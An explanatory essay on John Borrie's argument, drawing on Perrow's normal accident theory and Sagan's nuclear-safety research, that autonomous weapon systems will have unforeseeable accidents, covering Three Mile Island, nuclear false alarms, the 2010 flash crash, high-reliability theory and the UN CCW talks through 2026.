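# John Borrie on accidents in autonomous weapon systems, and his use of Charles Perrow's normal accident theory

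## Perrow's theory of accidents, Sagan's nuclear evidence and Borrie's starting point

John Borrie is a New Zealand disarmament specialist who worked for many years at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. He argues that autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once launched or switched on, will have accidents that their designers did not foresee and their operators cannot stop in time. He attributes these accidents to how the parts of such systems fit together, so in his view good engineering and careful crews can make them rarer but cannot rule them out.

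Borrie came to the subject from diplomacy. According to a profile by Chatham House, the London policy institute, he was deputy for disarmament at New Zealand's mission to the UN in Geneva from 1999 to 2002, then worked in the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross, and joined UNIDIR in 2004. He was a senior researcher there in 2014, when he began to write about accidents, and chief of research by the time of Borrie, Caughley and Wan's *Trends in Nuclear Risks* (2017). He later became special adviser on disarmament at New Zealand's foreign ministry. He took the theory behind his argument from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed a general theory of accidents from one at a nuclear power plant, and from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who tested Perrow's theory on nuclear weapons.

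### Complexity and coupling

Perrow starts from the fact that everything fails now and then. *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984) lists the things that can fail as design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment. Engineers expect such failures and add backups and alarms. Problems arise when two or more failures, each trivial and each with its own backup, interact in a way that nobody planned for.

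This is possible because of interactive complexity, which means that the parts of the system can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or immediately understand. One of Perrow's cases is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. When the crew turned water hoses on the fire, the water spread the oil. The cargo could affect the engine room because the two were close together, although no designer had connected them.

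Proximity, feedback loops and instruments that measure something only indirectly are all sources of complexity. So are parts that serve several functions, because one failure can then disable several things at once (a common-mode failure). Perrow contrasts complex interactions with linear ones, in which one step follows another in an expected order, or at least in plain view. He says the difference is a matter of degree, and that even the most complex systems consist mostly of linear interactions.

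Tight coupling means there is no slack between parts, so what happens in one quickly and directly affects another. In a tightly coupled process, steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there are few spare materials or people. Recovery depends mostly on safety devices planned in advance, whereas in a loosely coupled process people can improvise.

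The two properties vary independently, which gives Perrow a chart with four quarters:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

If a sorting machine breaks in a post office, everyone can see what has happened and the letters can wait. A university has many unexpected interactions, but Perrow points out in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, that it has enough slack to find a substitute for an absent teacher and to delay or retract a bad decision. A dam has no slack, and its failure can kill thousands. But engineers can understand why it failed, because a component gave way and took others with it. Perrow calls this a component failure accident.

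Only the nuclear plant combines the two properties. This combination matters because operators need time to work out what is going on in a complex system, and they don't have that time when the system is also tightly coupled. Perrow calls the result a system accident or normal accident, in which several failures interact unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. He puts chemical plants, aircraft and weapon systems in the same quarter of the chart.

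Redesign can move a system out of that quarter. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow flight lanes put more room between aircraft. Perrow advises sharply scaling back or abandoning a technology when no such redesign is possible and the potential for catastrophe is large enough.

### Three Mile Island

The accident that prompted the theory began 36 seconds after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Since the steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, the water around the core grew hotter and expanded, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down. So far everything had worked as it should. But the radioactive material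 in the core still gave off about 6 per cent of the earlier heat, which the plant had to remove.

Emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, but a closed valve on each of the two lines kept their water from reaching the steam generators. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noticed that the pumps were running but missed the two lights showing that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light; nobody knows why he missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in less than two minutes. It took eight minutes for someone to find the closed valves and open them.

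The relief valve was the more serious fault. It should have closed 13 seconds in, when the pressure had fallen back, but it stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, not whether the valve had closed. According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the staff therefore believed the valve was closed while coolant poured out through it. The leak lasted two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of the reactor system's capacity.

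The operators did not notice the large leak because they judged how much water was in the system by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, and that level was rising. From about five and a half minutes in, steam bubbles were forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the tank, so the gauge read high while the core was losing its coolant. The operators had also been trained to fear an overfull system. Two emergency injection pumps came on at the two-minute mark and began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, which was further evidence of the leak, but a valve there had been leaking before the accident and the pipe usually ran hot. About a hundred alarms also went off within minutes, which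 did not help the operators identify the important one.

Someone finally closed a backup valve at 6:22. High-pressure injection did not resume for almost another hour. More than half of the core melted, though the containment building held.

Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the crew could have handled any of them separately. In his account, the operators made things worse by doing what their training prescribed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found "human, institutional, and mechanical failures", called the operators' training deficient and held that they had taken improper actions. The two accounts agree on nearly all the facts but differ on whether a better-run plant would have avoided the accident.

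Some of the details support the Commission. Water leaking into an air line probably caused the first pumps to stop, and the company had not fixed the problem even though it had happened at least twice before. The eight minutes without emergency feedwater distracted the crew but otherwise had no significant effect on the outcome. Perrow concedes that people at the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he claims that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had. Three Mile Island alone cannot establish this, because not everyone there had tried hard.

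Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because, given a system's complexity and coupling, unexpected interactions of failures are bound to occur at some point, not because such accidents are common. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes. He does not count the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as system accidents, since people had made large and avoidable mistakes in each. Because his theory calls accidents inevitable but gives no rate for them, it is hard to refute with a clean safety record and of limited help to anyone who has to decide whether the risk is one in a hundred years or one in ten thousand.

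### Sagan's test

Testing Perrow's claim properly requires an organisation that tries hard to prevent accidents, so Sagan chose the one running the American nuclear arsenal. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he compared normal accident theory with high-reliability theory, the view that good organisation, training and culture can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe. He reasonably expected high-reliability theory to do better, since no American nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident and few organisations have had more money, discipline or motive to avoid one. Purcell writes in a review of the book that Sagan "competitively tests" the theories on the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning organisation at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland. Sagan asked which theory better explained what had happened in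 each case, including the near misses, and found more support for Perrow's.

Sagan's best-known case began around midnight on 25 October 1962, with American forces on high alert over Cuba. A guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so the klaxon that sounded was the order to take off. Pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear air-to-air weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his car's lights. The intruder at Duluth was later found to be a bear. A wiring fault that had done no harm until then had turned a security alarm in one state into a takeoff order for nuclear-armed aircraft in another.

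The same kind of interaction occurred at NORAD in November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a war exercise tape onto a computer and it fed data on an incoming nuclear attack into the live warning system. The operators found out the alarm was false because they could check it against the radars independently.

Sagan also added to the theory. Perrow had written mostly about the structure of systems, while Sagan stressed that the people who run them have limited knowledge and attention, and that groups among them have their own interests. Units that wanted to protect themselves reported badly and learned little from their mistakes, and safety lost out to other goals.

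The incidents show that the military's official confidence was misplaced, but they were near misses. A defender of the arsenal can reply that something stopped the sequence each time, and that in 1979 it was a backup designed for the purpose. The bear incident is more troubling, since a man in a car stopped the aircraft. Sagan's evidence is strong against the belief that a disciplined organisation can foresee how its parts will interact, but weaker on whether one of those interactions must eventually end in an explosion.

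### Borrie's nuclear paper

In *A Limit to Safety*, Borrie (2014) applied Perrow's and Sagan's work to an ongoing policy dispute. UNIDIR published the paper on 23 November 2014, ahead of an intergovernmental conference in Vienna on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. Borrie argued against defenders of nuclear deterrence, who hold that a detonation in a populated area is so unlikely that the risk is acceptable.

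He replies mainly that deterrence itself requires the dangerous combination of complexity and tight coupling. A threat to retaliate is credible only if the weapons are ready to fire when an attack is on its way, perhaps within minutes. Detection, command and launch systems must therefore work together, which makes them complex, and work fast, which makes them tightly coupled. Borrie cites Bruce Blair, a former US Air Force officer, who found that measures to allow rapid use competed with measures to prevent accidental use, above all in a crisis. Taking weapons off high alert would loosen the coupling, and Borrie notes that governments and experts have long asked for it. In his view some risk would remain even then, since an arsenal with all risk removed could no longer deter.

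He adds that organisations do not reliably choose safety even when they can. In the 1970s the US Air Force resisted extra safety devices for its warheads because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. The United States also kept its liquid-fuelled Titan missiles in service longer than was safe, as bargaining chips for arms control talks.

Borrie's main illustration of a complex interaction is the false alarm of 3 June 1980, which he describes more fully in his chapter of *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. At 02.26 NORAD commanders telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 220 Soviet missiles on their way. A few minutes later they called back and raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to tell the president, who would have had only minutes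 to decide on retaliation, when he learned in a third call that there was no attack. Technicians eventually traced the alarm to a failed computer chip that had cost less than a dollar.

The example fits Perrow's definition less neatly than Borrie suggests, because a single failed part started it and Perrow reserves "system accident" for several failures that interact. The case for calling it a system failure is that one cheap chip in the warning network could produce convincing signs of an attack, and that the response had to begin before anyone could find the fault. Borrie also reproduces a Chatham House list of 13 cases of near-nuclear use, but the stated cause is a technical fault in only two of them, the chip and a Soviet false alarm in 1983. Most of the others involve escalating conflicts, miscommunication or misperception. They show that nuclear weapons are dangerous, but not necessarily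 that Perrow is right about why.

Borrie does not put a number on the risk, and says that any estimate depends on contestable assumptions. Following Sagan, he argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who say the weapons can be managed safely for ever, and who in Sagan's words point to "a perfect safety record that never really existed". Secrecy strengthens the case for this, because the states that own the weapons also hold most of the evidence about their accidents. Placing the burden there does not establish how large the danger is, but it means that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not enough to prove the weapons safe.

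Borrie had applied the same ideas to autonomous weapons just over five weeks before the nuclear paper appeared. On 16 October 2014, he gave a fifteen-minute talk on "catastrophic accidents in complex systems" and what they mean for human control of weapons, at a lunchtime event in New York listed in UNIDIR's *Weapons, technology and human control* (2014). UNIDIR's 2016 report on accidents with autonomous weapons cites the talk.

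## Borrie's argument that autonomous weapons will have system accidents

Borrie made his case about autonomous weapons most fully in UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). The report carries no author's name, but Borrie later identified himself as its principal author, in a footnote to his 2019 chapter for SIPRI. The argument has three premises:

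1. The debate about who answers for a machine's unlawful attack leaves out accidents.
2. Autonomous weapons will probably be complex and tightly coupled, or will belong to larger systems that are.
3. In such systems, parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot observe and can only infer. Some of these hidden interactions eventually cause serious accidents.

Borrie concludes that autonomous weapons are likely to have lethal accidents, and that governments should consider this when deciding whether to allow them.

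### Accidents and the law

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In the early years they mostly debated a "responsibility gap", meaning that nobody might be accountable if a machine chose a target and broke the laws of war. Borrie (2016) objected that "apportioning responsibility takes us so far" in *Unintentional risks*, a set of slides for a meeting in Geneva that April. Knowing whom to blame does not prevent an accident that nobody foresaw. The laws of war also apply only in armed conflict, but an armed machine on patrol in peacetime could kill a bystander or turn a crisis into a war.

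This is mostly right, though legal responsibility gives manufacturers and commanders a reason to be careful about the dangers they can foresee. Borrie acknowledges that several speakers at the CCW had mentioned unintended risks that month. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, separated the two issues more clearly in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He assumed the weapon performs its task lawfully under most conditions, then asked what happens when it goes wrong.

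Borrie distinguishes failures from accidents. Following a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, he defines a failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, whatever the cause. An accident is a failure that harms people nobody meant to harm, or harms people at a time or place nobody intended. A drone that loses its radio link and crashes in an empty field has failed without causing an accident. If a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and fires on it, that is an accident, even though the drone may appear to be working perfectly.

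The 2016 report also maps the possible causes of failure, based on a discussion among experts whom UNIDIR had brought together:

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adversary | Hacking, jamming, false signals, civilians used as shields |
| Environment | Civilian objects that resemble targets; circumstances that change after launch |
| Operator | Poor training, too much trust in the machine, unplanned uses |
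| Interface | Badly designed displays and controls |
| Weapon and code | Coding errors, poor design, too little testing |
| Interactions | Hidden effects between parts; unintended clashes between machines |

Most of these causes can be explained without Perrow's theory. A coding error can kill people by itself, which Perrow would call a component failure accident, and hacking is sabotage. Borrie is therefore arguing both that autonomous weapons can fail in many ordinary ways, which few engineers would dispute, and that some accidents will come from combinations nobody thought to test. Only the second claim supports the conclusion that accidents are unavoidable.

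*Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that scholars who apply Perrow's theory or the rival high-reliability theory to military software draw the boundaries of their analysis too narrowly. It looks for the causes of accidents in how armed forces buy systems and how developers write the software. Borrie's map partly answers this criticism because it includes coding, design and testing, but he says little about procurement.

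### How complex and how tightly coupled

Borrie writes that autonomous weapons are "likely" to be both highly complex and very tightly coupled. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, since he places no particular weapon on Perrow's chart and offers no way to score one. He also had no accident record to consult, because by his own account armed forces had deployed few if any such weapons in 2016.

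Armed forces want autonomy partly because machines react faster than people and can operate where nobody can reach them. Borrie argues that both advantages remove the slack an operator would need to correct a mistake. Another of his reasons is that the inner workings of machine-learning systems are opaque even to the people who run them.

The argument is weaker for some weapons than for others. Borrie mentions close-in air defence as one of the few areas where machines already had some freedom to fire. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is tightly coupled because it has only seconds to act, but its interactions are fairly simple. It does one job in a small area, and the crew on board can switch it off. In Perrow's scheme, it is closer to a dam than to a nuclear plant. But if a navy connects the gun to other ships' radars, the system that identifies friendly aircraft and a group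 of armed drones, an error in one of these could reach the gun by a route its designers never considered.

Elsewhere in the report, Borrie makes a more modest claim, that at least some autonomous weapons would be complex and tightly coupled, or part of larger systems that are. This claim is easier to defend and is enough for his purpose. It also points to a weakness in legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether each new weapon is lawful, but a review of the weapon alone could miss a danger that arises from its connections to other systems.

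Borrie writes in a heading that accidents are "inevitable" in complex and tightly coupled systems. Since he holds that autonomous weapons will probably be such systems, he can conclude only that they will probably have system accidents.

### Hidden interactions and the flash crash

Operators usually notice a hidden interaction by its results. Borrie stresses feedback loops that lie outside the operators' understanding of the system, which may lead them to reject correct readings, as operators did at Three Mile Island. The problem is worse when a weapon is out of contact. Navies cannot communicate continuously with a robot submarine, and a stealthy drone may have to limit its transmissions, so operators have to give these machines more freedom to act. Nobody may be monitoring such a machine when it starts to behave strangely.

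The danger grows when machines interact with other machines. Borrie compares this with flash crashes in financial markets, and credits the concern to Scharre and the roboticist Noel Sharkey. He gives no figures, but the best-known crash, on 6 May 2010, shows how the mechanism works. That afternoon the Dow Jones index fell to almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, a drop of about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes. According to the US securities and futures regulators, the trigger was an investment company's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

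High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers.

The loop ran between programs that belonged to different owners, and no owner could see all of it. It is a good example of a hidden interaction. It also goes beyond Perrow's theory, because he defines a system accident by several failures, and here every program did what its owner had told it to do. Rival armed forces would know even less about each other's software than traders do.

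The comparison is weaker on how the process stops. The futures exchange had an automatic safeguard that halted trading in the contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No similar body can halt two hostile armies, and deaths can't be reversed, so a "flash war" could be much worse than a flash crash. On the other hand, trading programs all react to the same prices many times a second, while most weapons have to travel, find a target and use up ammunition. After a mistaken clash between two robot patrol boats, governments could have hours to prevent another. The analogy fits best where many fast weapons from opposing sides are close together and already have permission to fire.

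### The disasters Borrie cites

Borrie argues that catastrophes happen despite careful design, training and backups, and gives as examples the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, the loss of two American space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster of 2010. They are poor examples of system accidents. Perrow had written in 1994, and again in 1999, that Chernobyl and the loss of *Challenger*, the first of the two shuttles, were not system accidents because they were avoidable.

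The other two accidents happened after Perrow wrote, and neither clearly fits his theory. *Columbia* broke up in 2003 because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. The investigators held that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. A presidential commission traced the Deepwater Horizon blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and two of its contractors.

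These cases support a different worry, that organisations cut corners even when they have every reason to be careful. This applies to armed forces too, especially when they are rushing to field a new weapon, but better management could in principle prevent it. Borrie's conclusion has to be supported by accidents that would have happened even under good management, and Sagan's nuclear incidents are better evidence of those.

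### The two weights of nuclear command

Borrie's 2019 chapter discusses nuclear command and control, which already combines automation with extreme time pressure. He compares it to a dumb-bell. One weight is the satellites, radars and computers that detect an attack, and the other is the equipment and procedures that carry out a launch order. Both are often highly automated. The bar between them is assessment and decision, which as far as he knows people have kept for themselves. In Perrow's terms, this human step provides the slack that keeps a false alarm from starting a war. "The weights should not touch," Borrie writes, meaning that software should not extend from detection all the way through the decision to launch.

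Borrie's example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Petrov was on watch in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States, and he had to decide whether to believe it. He doubted that the Americans would attack with only five missiles when they must expect massive retaliation. He was right, because the system had mistaken a reflection off clouds for missile plumes.

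Petrov used an understanding of strategy that the warning system lacked, which is a good reason to keep people involved. But his reasoning depended on the small number of missiles reported. In 1980, a faulty chip caused an American false alarm that reported 2,200 missiles, and an officer who reasoned as Petrov did might well have believed it. Human judgement works as a safeguard only if the false alarm looks implausible, or if there is time and independent evidence to check it.

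In 1985 the Soviet Union introduced Dead Hand, a system meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. Accounts of it differ, but in Borrie's, leaders could switch it on in a crisis, and it then monitored seismic, radiation and air pressure data for signs of nuclear explosions. If it detected them and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a few duty officers in a bunker. The Soviet Union apparently thought this would make the world more stable, because its leaders could wait instead of launching in haste. People still had the final say, but Borrie doubts that officers drilled to follow a checklist would have exercised much judgement. The United States never built an equivalent, for fear of accidents.

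Borrie accepts that better automated systems could help leaders understand a crisis more clearly, and he finds it hard to imagine a state explicitly handing the launch decision to a machine in the near future. He is more concerned about a gradual change in which software shapes more and more of what decision makers see, until their approval adds little.

### Software that only recommends targets

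In the 2016 report, Borrie adopts the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers only what the machine does after launch, but he warns that it may be too narrow. The same concern applies to software that helps to choose targets or plan strikes before launch. Such software is not itself a weapon, and a person still gives the order, but its errors can also kill people. In 2019 he cited Project Maven, in which the US military used neural networks to sort data for the fight against Islamic State.

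Maven became central to an argument about a strike in 2026. On 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

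The software's role is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told its reporters that they blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September in "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery". David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI".

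If Bloomberg's account is correct, Borrie's warning applies to the Minab strike. The missiles were not autonomous weapons under the usual definition, and nothing suggests that they missed their aim point, so the fault would lie in the process that chose the school as a target. The strike would be harder to classify as a system accident. Several failures apparently combined, as Perrow's definition requires, but old images and an understaffed office are the kind of avoidable failures that led Perrow to exclude *Challenger* from that category.

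Defenders of such software argue that it can make strikes more precise. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose there after Maven was introduced, though the rise alone does not show that the software caused it.

### Three policy options and the UN talks

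The 2016 report ends with three things that governments could do. The most far-reaching is to prohibit autonomous weapons as a precaution, or to suspend their introduction until states agree how to prevent accidents and verify that everyone complies. Those who want to introduce a weapon would have to demonstrate that it is safe. Borrie had wanted to shift the burden of proof in the same way for nuclear weapons. He does not say so, but if testing cannot reveal every hidden interaction, no developer can prove that a complex autonomous weapon is free of them, and the requirement amounts to a ban unless states first agree how much risk is acceptable. To set that level, states would need to compare the weapon with the alternatives, including soldiers, who also kill the wrong people by accident, and Borrie does not make this comparison.

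Borrie also considers an idea from the legal scholars Nehal Bhuta and Stavros-Evdokimos Pantazopoulos, a set of technical standards with procedures for verification, risk assessment, training and fail-safe devices. He thinks this is worth exploring but suspects that reliable fail-safes may be a "pipe dream". His least ambitious proposal is that states put accidents on the agenda of the CCW and treat safety as part of meaningful human control, the loosely defined standard for how far people must control the use of force. He admits that this might not solve anything.

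The CCW talks have since made some progress towards the last proposal. In 2023 states asked a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of a possible agreement, and its Dutch chair produced a series of drafts. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, contained several measures against the accidents that Borrie describes. States would limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks that a weapon could make by itself. They would ensure that the weapon could not significantly change its mission without human intervention, including by learning during use. They would also ensure that people could deactivate it in time or that it would disable or destroy itself. Limits on time and area restrict how far the damage from hidden interactions can spread, but they do not prevent the interactions. Self-deactivation is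 most useful when the operator has lost contact with the weapon.

Some participants in a meeting early in 2026 pointed out that the draft no longer contained other agreed safety language, on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 14 No. 1*. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for it back, arguing that nobody can adequately understand a weapon's effects without it. Turkey wanted less such language. According to a United Nations transcript of the talks, its delegate insisted that the references to human control created no new legal standard and did not require constant control over a weapon.

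By September 2026, more than 70 states supported the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the final report left out some of the progress but was good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

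A review conference in Geneva was to make the decision that November. Most states there backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW works by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries weakened the text until, in the early hours of 21 November, Russia refused even the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding, so the safety measures in the 2025 draft are not binding on anyone.

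## Whether good organisation, backups and human operators can prevent the accidents

Without binding rules, the safety of autonomous weapons depends mainly on the armed forces that buy and use them. High-reliability theory offers some hope, because its supporters developed it partly by watching the US Navy run aircraft carriers with few accidents. Borrie doubts that the same methods would work for weapons that attack by themselves.

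### What the researchers saw at sea

Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began the research at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, as Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. They looked for organisations that could have failed catastrophically many times but hadn't. They judged them by rates, such as collisions per aircraft movement, so an organisation could qualify without a perfect record.

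*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on aircraft carriers at sea, which took place under the most extreme conditions of any activity the researchers studied. A carrier launches and lands jets on a short, crowded deck, with fuel and explosives close by. The work is so complex that nobody on or off the ship knows every task and the order in which the tasks should be done. The researchers expected sailors to follow procedures strictly because a warship has a steep hierarchy, and were surprised at how flexible they were. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck who saw a danger could stop flight operations without first asking an officer. Many people also monitored each landing and checked one another's decisions.

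La Porte and another colleague, Paula Consolini, found a similar habit in air traffic control. When traffic was heavy, supervisors also watched the controllers' work constantly. Controllers retrained continually, which let them rehearse rare situations.

Roberts notes that the team studied units within large organisations, which did not necessarily represent the whole. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), who criticise both theories, list stable technical processes among the hallmarks of high-reliability organisations. A navy with a new and frequently updated autonomous weapon would not have such processes. Perrow attributes part of air traffic control's safety to the slack that separation rules put between aircraft, so it is weaker evidence against him than it looks.

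### Sagan's comparison

Sagan compared the two theories on seven points, and Borrie reproduced the comparison in the 2016 UNIDIR report. In simpler words, it runs as follows:

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidents** | Good design and management can prevent them | They are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems |
| **Priorities** | Safety comes first | Safety competes with other goals |
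| **Backups** | They make a system more reliable than its parts | They often cause accidents by adding complexity, hiding faults and encouraging risks |
| **Decisions** | People on the spot should make them | Complexity requires people on the spot, but tight coupling requires central control |
| **Culture** | Shared habits help operators respond correctly | The necessary discipline and isolation are incompatible with democratic values |
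| **Training** | Constant practice keeps operations reliable | Nobody can practise for events that are unimagined, too dangerous or politically unacceptable |
| **Learning** | Organisations learn by trial and error | People deny responsibility, report badly and rewrite history |

The objection about culture matters little here, since armed forces already have the discipline that would be out of place in civilian life. Perrow's argument about decisions matters more. He thinks that no organisation can both leave decisions to people on the spot and control them centrally. The best reply is the research on aircraft carriers, which found that authority on a ship shifted with the situation. Authority cannot shift in this way once an autonomous weapon is out of contact, because nobody is on the spot and the weapon applies choices that its developers and commanders made earlier.

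Training is similarly limited because navies cannot rehearse encounters with an enemy's secret weapons, whereas carrier crews can practise landings thousands of times.

### Safety against an enemy

Borrie's main objection to relying on high-reliability theory is that armed forces have goals besides safety. A commander planning a surprise attack may want radio silence, even though it stops operators from monitoring a weapon and shutting it down. Commanders also don't want their weapons to be too predictable, because the enemy could exploit that. The carrier research may understate such conflicts. Many of the military operations that high-reliability researchers studied took place outside combat, and *Machine Failing* points out that commanders there could protect safety from competing goals.

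In war, an enemy is also trying to cause failures. Scharre's 2016 report contrasts this with a nuclear plant, where everyone involved wants safe operation. An enemy can jam a weapon, feed it false signals, or learn its behaviour well enough to trick it. Peacetime accident statistics are of little use for estimating how often such attacks would succeed.

Borrie's third point is that a culture of reliability among people may not extend to a machine acting alone. A sailor who halts operations on a flight deck has noticed something wrong and knows that the officers will back the decision. A weapon out of contact with its operators has only the responses that its developers gave it.

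Developers could make those responses cautious. Scharre describes three designs for an unmanned vehicle that loses its radio link. In the design he calls fail-safe, the vehicle could attack only targets that people had already approved. In the fail-dangerous design, it could also use limited force to defend itself, and in the fail-deadly design, it could continue to attack new targets. The fail-safe design would prevent many accidents, but an enemy could stop the vehicle from attacking new targets by jamming the link. An armed force could therefore have a military reason to reject the design it knew was safest.

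### Backups

Engineers add redundancy so that a system survives when one part fails, as a skydiver carries a reserve parachute. Borrie writes in the UNIDIR report that redundancy can also cause accidents. Additional parts can affect each other in more ways and make it harder for operators to see what is happening. The sabotage alarm that nearly sent nuclear-armed interceptors into the air in 1962 was a safeguard. People may also take more risks when they expect a backup to save them.

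Backups give less protection than they seem to when one cause can disable all of them. Suppose a weapon has two sensors for recognising civilian vehicles, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together once in a million uses (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if 5 per cent of each sensor's failures have a shared cause that disables both, such as fog, they fail together about once in 20,000 uses (0.05 × 1/1,000), which is 50 times as often. The second sensor is still worth having, because a single sensor would fail 20 times as often as the pair.

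A disaster of this kind occurred at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in 2011. According to Scharre, the plant had protection against earthquakes, flooding and loss of power, but the earthquake that cut its power also sent waves more than 40 feet high over its 30-foot flood walls. The water disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

Borrie's 2019 chapter, in the volume edited by Boulanin, contains a good counterexample. In 1979 an exercise tape loaded into a computer by mistake set off an alarm, and operators found that it was false by checking their radars. The United States deliberately compared different kinds of sensor, which Borrie calls a practical example of redundancy. The check worked because the tape had no effect on what the radars detected. Independent sensors were expensive, and the Soviet early-warning system did not always have them.

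Redundancy is therefore less dangerous than the pessimistic column of Sagan's table suggests, if the backups are independent and operators have time to consult them. Two copies of the same targeting software would not be independent backups, because they would make the same mistake.

### The human supervisor

Some participants in the UN talks treated a human supervisor as a backup for an autonomous weapon. Borrie replies by citing what researchers call the substitution myth, the mistaken belief that automation takes over some human work and leaves the rest unchanged. In practice, the operator's remaining work changes to monitoring a machine and taking over when it fails, often at the hardest moment.

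The loss of Air France Flight 447 shows the difficulty of relying on human operators to prevent accidents. In June 2009, ice disabled the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. Scharre notes that the plane was flying normally and that the pilots recognised the loss of speed readings within 11 seconds. But they misunderstood how the aircraft was behaving and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died.

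Borrie takes from David Woods, an expert on how people work with machines, three conditions that together make such surprises a particular problem:

- The machine acts without an immediate instruction from a person.
- Its operators do not fully understand how it works in different situations.
- It gives them little information about what it is doing and will do next.

Borrie expects autonomous weapons to meet all three. Better displays and training could improve operators' understanding while a weapon is in contact, but the weapon's purpose is to act without an immediate instruction.

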